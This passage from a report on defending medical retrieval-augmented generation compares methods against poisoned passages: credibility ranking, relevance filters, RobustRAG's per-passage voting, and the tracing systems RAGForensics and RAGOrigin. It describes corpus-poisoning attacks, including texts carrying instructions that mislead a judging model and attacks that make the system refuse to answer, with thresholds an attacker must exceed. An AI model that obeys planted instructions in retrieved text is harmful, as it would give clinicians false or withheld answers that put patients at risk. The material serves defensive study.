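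The new method improved on BM25 by 41% and 33%. The best earlier method also compares documents with scientific articles, so that comparison accounts for much of the gain, and the written summary adds the rest. The measure combines relevance and credibility, so it can't show whether the system lost useful pages to avoid false ones. The documents were ordinary web pages, none of them written to defeat this ranking.

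The accuracy score depends on the quality of the summary behind it. For a question about whether 5G antennas cause COVID-19, most of the retrieved sentences were about unrelated subjects, such as data networks and railway crossings. The model correctly concluded that no statistically significant evidence supports the link, but it cited a survey sentence that does not support this conclusion. The sentence was about how people had rated reasons for not getting vaccinated.

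PubMed Central can contain the false claim, as it did with the *Cureus* paper that mentioned bixonimania. A summary based on that paper could have led the system to rank pages that repeated the hoax above pages that doubted it. For a medical corpus that already consists of PubMed text, the method would need a reference more reliable than the corpus.

### Relevance filters and separate answers

Kim and colleagues trained a filter on their experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. When they used it without rewriting the search, the results were mixed. With 16 passages, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MedQA from 66.0% to 72.0% but lowered it on MMLU from 76.4% to 75.8%. With a single passage, it lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on MedMCQA from 78.2% to 74.2%.

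The filter does not check whether passages are true, so it would probably keep a false passage that answers the question directly, and it might discard relevant passages that contradict the false one.

Another approach, RobustRAG, limits the influence of any single passage. The model answers from each retrieved passage separately and the system then combines the answers, so an isolated false passage affects only one of them. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method fails when more than half of the retrieved texts are adversarial. If 32 snippets are retrieved, an attacker would need at least 17 of them to be adversarial.

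In medicine, fewer false passages might be enough, because irrelevant passages give the model nothing to answer from. In Kim and colleagues' tests, only three or four of the 16 retrieved passages were relevant on average. If the model drew no answer from the rest, four false passages could outnumber the relevant ones, and a single false passage might determine the answer when the search finds nothing relevant.

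Answering from each passage separately also reduces coverage when a question needs evidence from several passages, as the MedQA question about ALS and the gene SOD1 does. Several outdated passages could outweigh a correct but uncommon finding. The method also requires a separate model call for every passage. With MedRAG's default of 32 passages, that means 32 calls instead of one.

Combining the answers also assumes that the passages are independent, which is wrong when several of them repeat one fabricated trial.

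### Tracing a wrong answer to its passage

When a user reports a wrong answer, the operator can look for the text that caused it. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, a system that does this. It retrieves the top k texts for the user's question and has a language model judge whether each one encourages the reported answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It removes the texts that do and searches again, repeating this until it has k texts that the model classifies as harmless.

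In tests on three general question sets, RAGForensics missed at most 3.2% of the adversarial texts and wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the clean ones. It also worked against texts written to mislead the judging model.

Many of the same researchers later found attacks that defeated RAGForensics. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, it missed between 61% and 80% of the adversarial texts in four attacks on one question set. These attacks make the system refuse to answer, and their texts contain instructions that misled the judging model. After the researchers deleted everything RAGForensics had flagged, the attacks still worked on 68% to 93% of the questions. RAGForensics had earlier succeeded against misleading texts, but those tests covered only the attacks its designers thought of.

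Their newer system, RAGOrigin, relies less on a model's assessment of each text. It divides the ranked texts into groups of k and has the model answer the question from each group in turn, stopping once half of the groups tested so far do not produce the wrong answer. For example, if k is 5 and the top five texts produce the wrong answer but the next five do not, the search ends with ten suspect texts.

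RAGOrigin then gives each suspect three scores:

- how closely its embedding matches the question's;
- how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the text;
- how likely that model is to produce the wrong answer after reading it.

The method puts the scores on a common scale, averages them, and splits the suspect texts into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group. It identifies the texts in the high-scoring group as responsible.

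Across nine attacks and five general question sets, the tracing method missed fewer than 1% of the adversarial texts and wrongly flagged at most 3% of the clean ones. Deleting the flagged texts cut the attacks' success rate to 1% or less. Each trace took about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost no more than $0.0004 in model fees.

Tracing largely avoids the base-rate problem that affects a search of the whole corpus. If five of the ten suspect texts in each incident are adversarial, a 3% false alarm rate means wrongly removing about one clean text every seven incidents. By contrast, Xian and colleagues' detector would have to search the whole corpus for 100 adversarial passages among 24 million.

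Tracing's main limitation is that it begins only after someone notices a wrong answer. Most of the physicians who made harmful decisions in the neurocritical care trial reported nothing unusual. A wrong but plausible dose might never lead to a report.

Both systems also assume that the reported answer is wrong. If a user reports a correct answer, by mistake or on purpose, tracing will identify the passages that support it, and automatic deletion would remove good evidence. A clinician should therefore check the answer before anyone deletes a text. The clinician may also find that the traced passage is a misprint or an old guideline, which the operator would also want to correct.

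Some wrong answers come from the model's own training. RAGForensics tests for this by removing the suspected texts and asking the question again. If the answer stays the same, the texts probably did not cause it.

### Records of where text came from

After finding a false snippet, the operator also needs to learn how it got into the corpus. A PubMed snippet can be traced to its journal and authors by its record number. A Textbooks snippet has only the name of a book, so the operator can't tell from it whether an error came from the printed page, the conversion to text or a later change to the file. To find out, the operator needs to keep the original file, its version and the date of download. A log of the snippets behind each answer would also let the operator find other patients whose answers used the same false text.

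The US health department's 2024 HTI-1 rule requires developers of certified electronic health record software to let users see the source of evidence-based decision support, including a citation to the research or guideline, the developer's name, and the release and revision dates. In December 2025, the department proposed dropping such requirements, so developers need to check which still apply. A citation helps a clinician find the original guideline, but it does not show whether the searchable copy still matches it.
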